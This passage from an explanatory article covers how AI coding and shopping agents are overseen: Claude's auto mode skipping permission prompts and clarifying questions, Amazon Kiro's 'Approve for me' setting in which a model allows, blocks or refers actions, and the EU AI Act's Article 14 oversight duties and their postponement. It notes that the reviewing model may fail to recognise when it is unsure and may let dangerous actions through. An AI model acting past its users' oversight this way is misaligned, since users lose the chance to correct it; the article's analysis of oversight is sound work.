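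Auto mode can make the ambiguity worse, because it also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user may not miss the permission prompts, since she approved nearly all of them anyway, but losing the questions could hurt her more, because her answers would have given the agent information it lacked.

Amazon's Kiro keeps a larger role for the user. Its "Approve for me" setting, introduced in November 2026 and off by default, has a model review any action that the user's own rules don't cover. The model can allow the action, block it, or refer it to the user when unsure. In a week of use inside Amazon, rules covered about 70 percent of actions and the model reviewed the rest. It referred about 2 percent of those, so the user saw roughly six prompts for every 1,000 actions. She could read that few properly, but this helps only if the model is good at recognizing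 when it is unsure. Giri and Raina don't report how many dangerous actions the model allowed.

### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

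Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In a high-risk system, an automated check could supplement a human overseer who is able to intervene, but could not replace them. Most coding and shopping agents are probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 would not apply to their gates.

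These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
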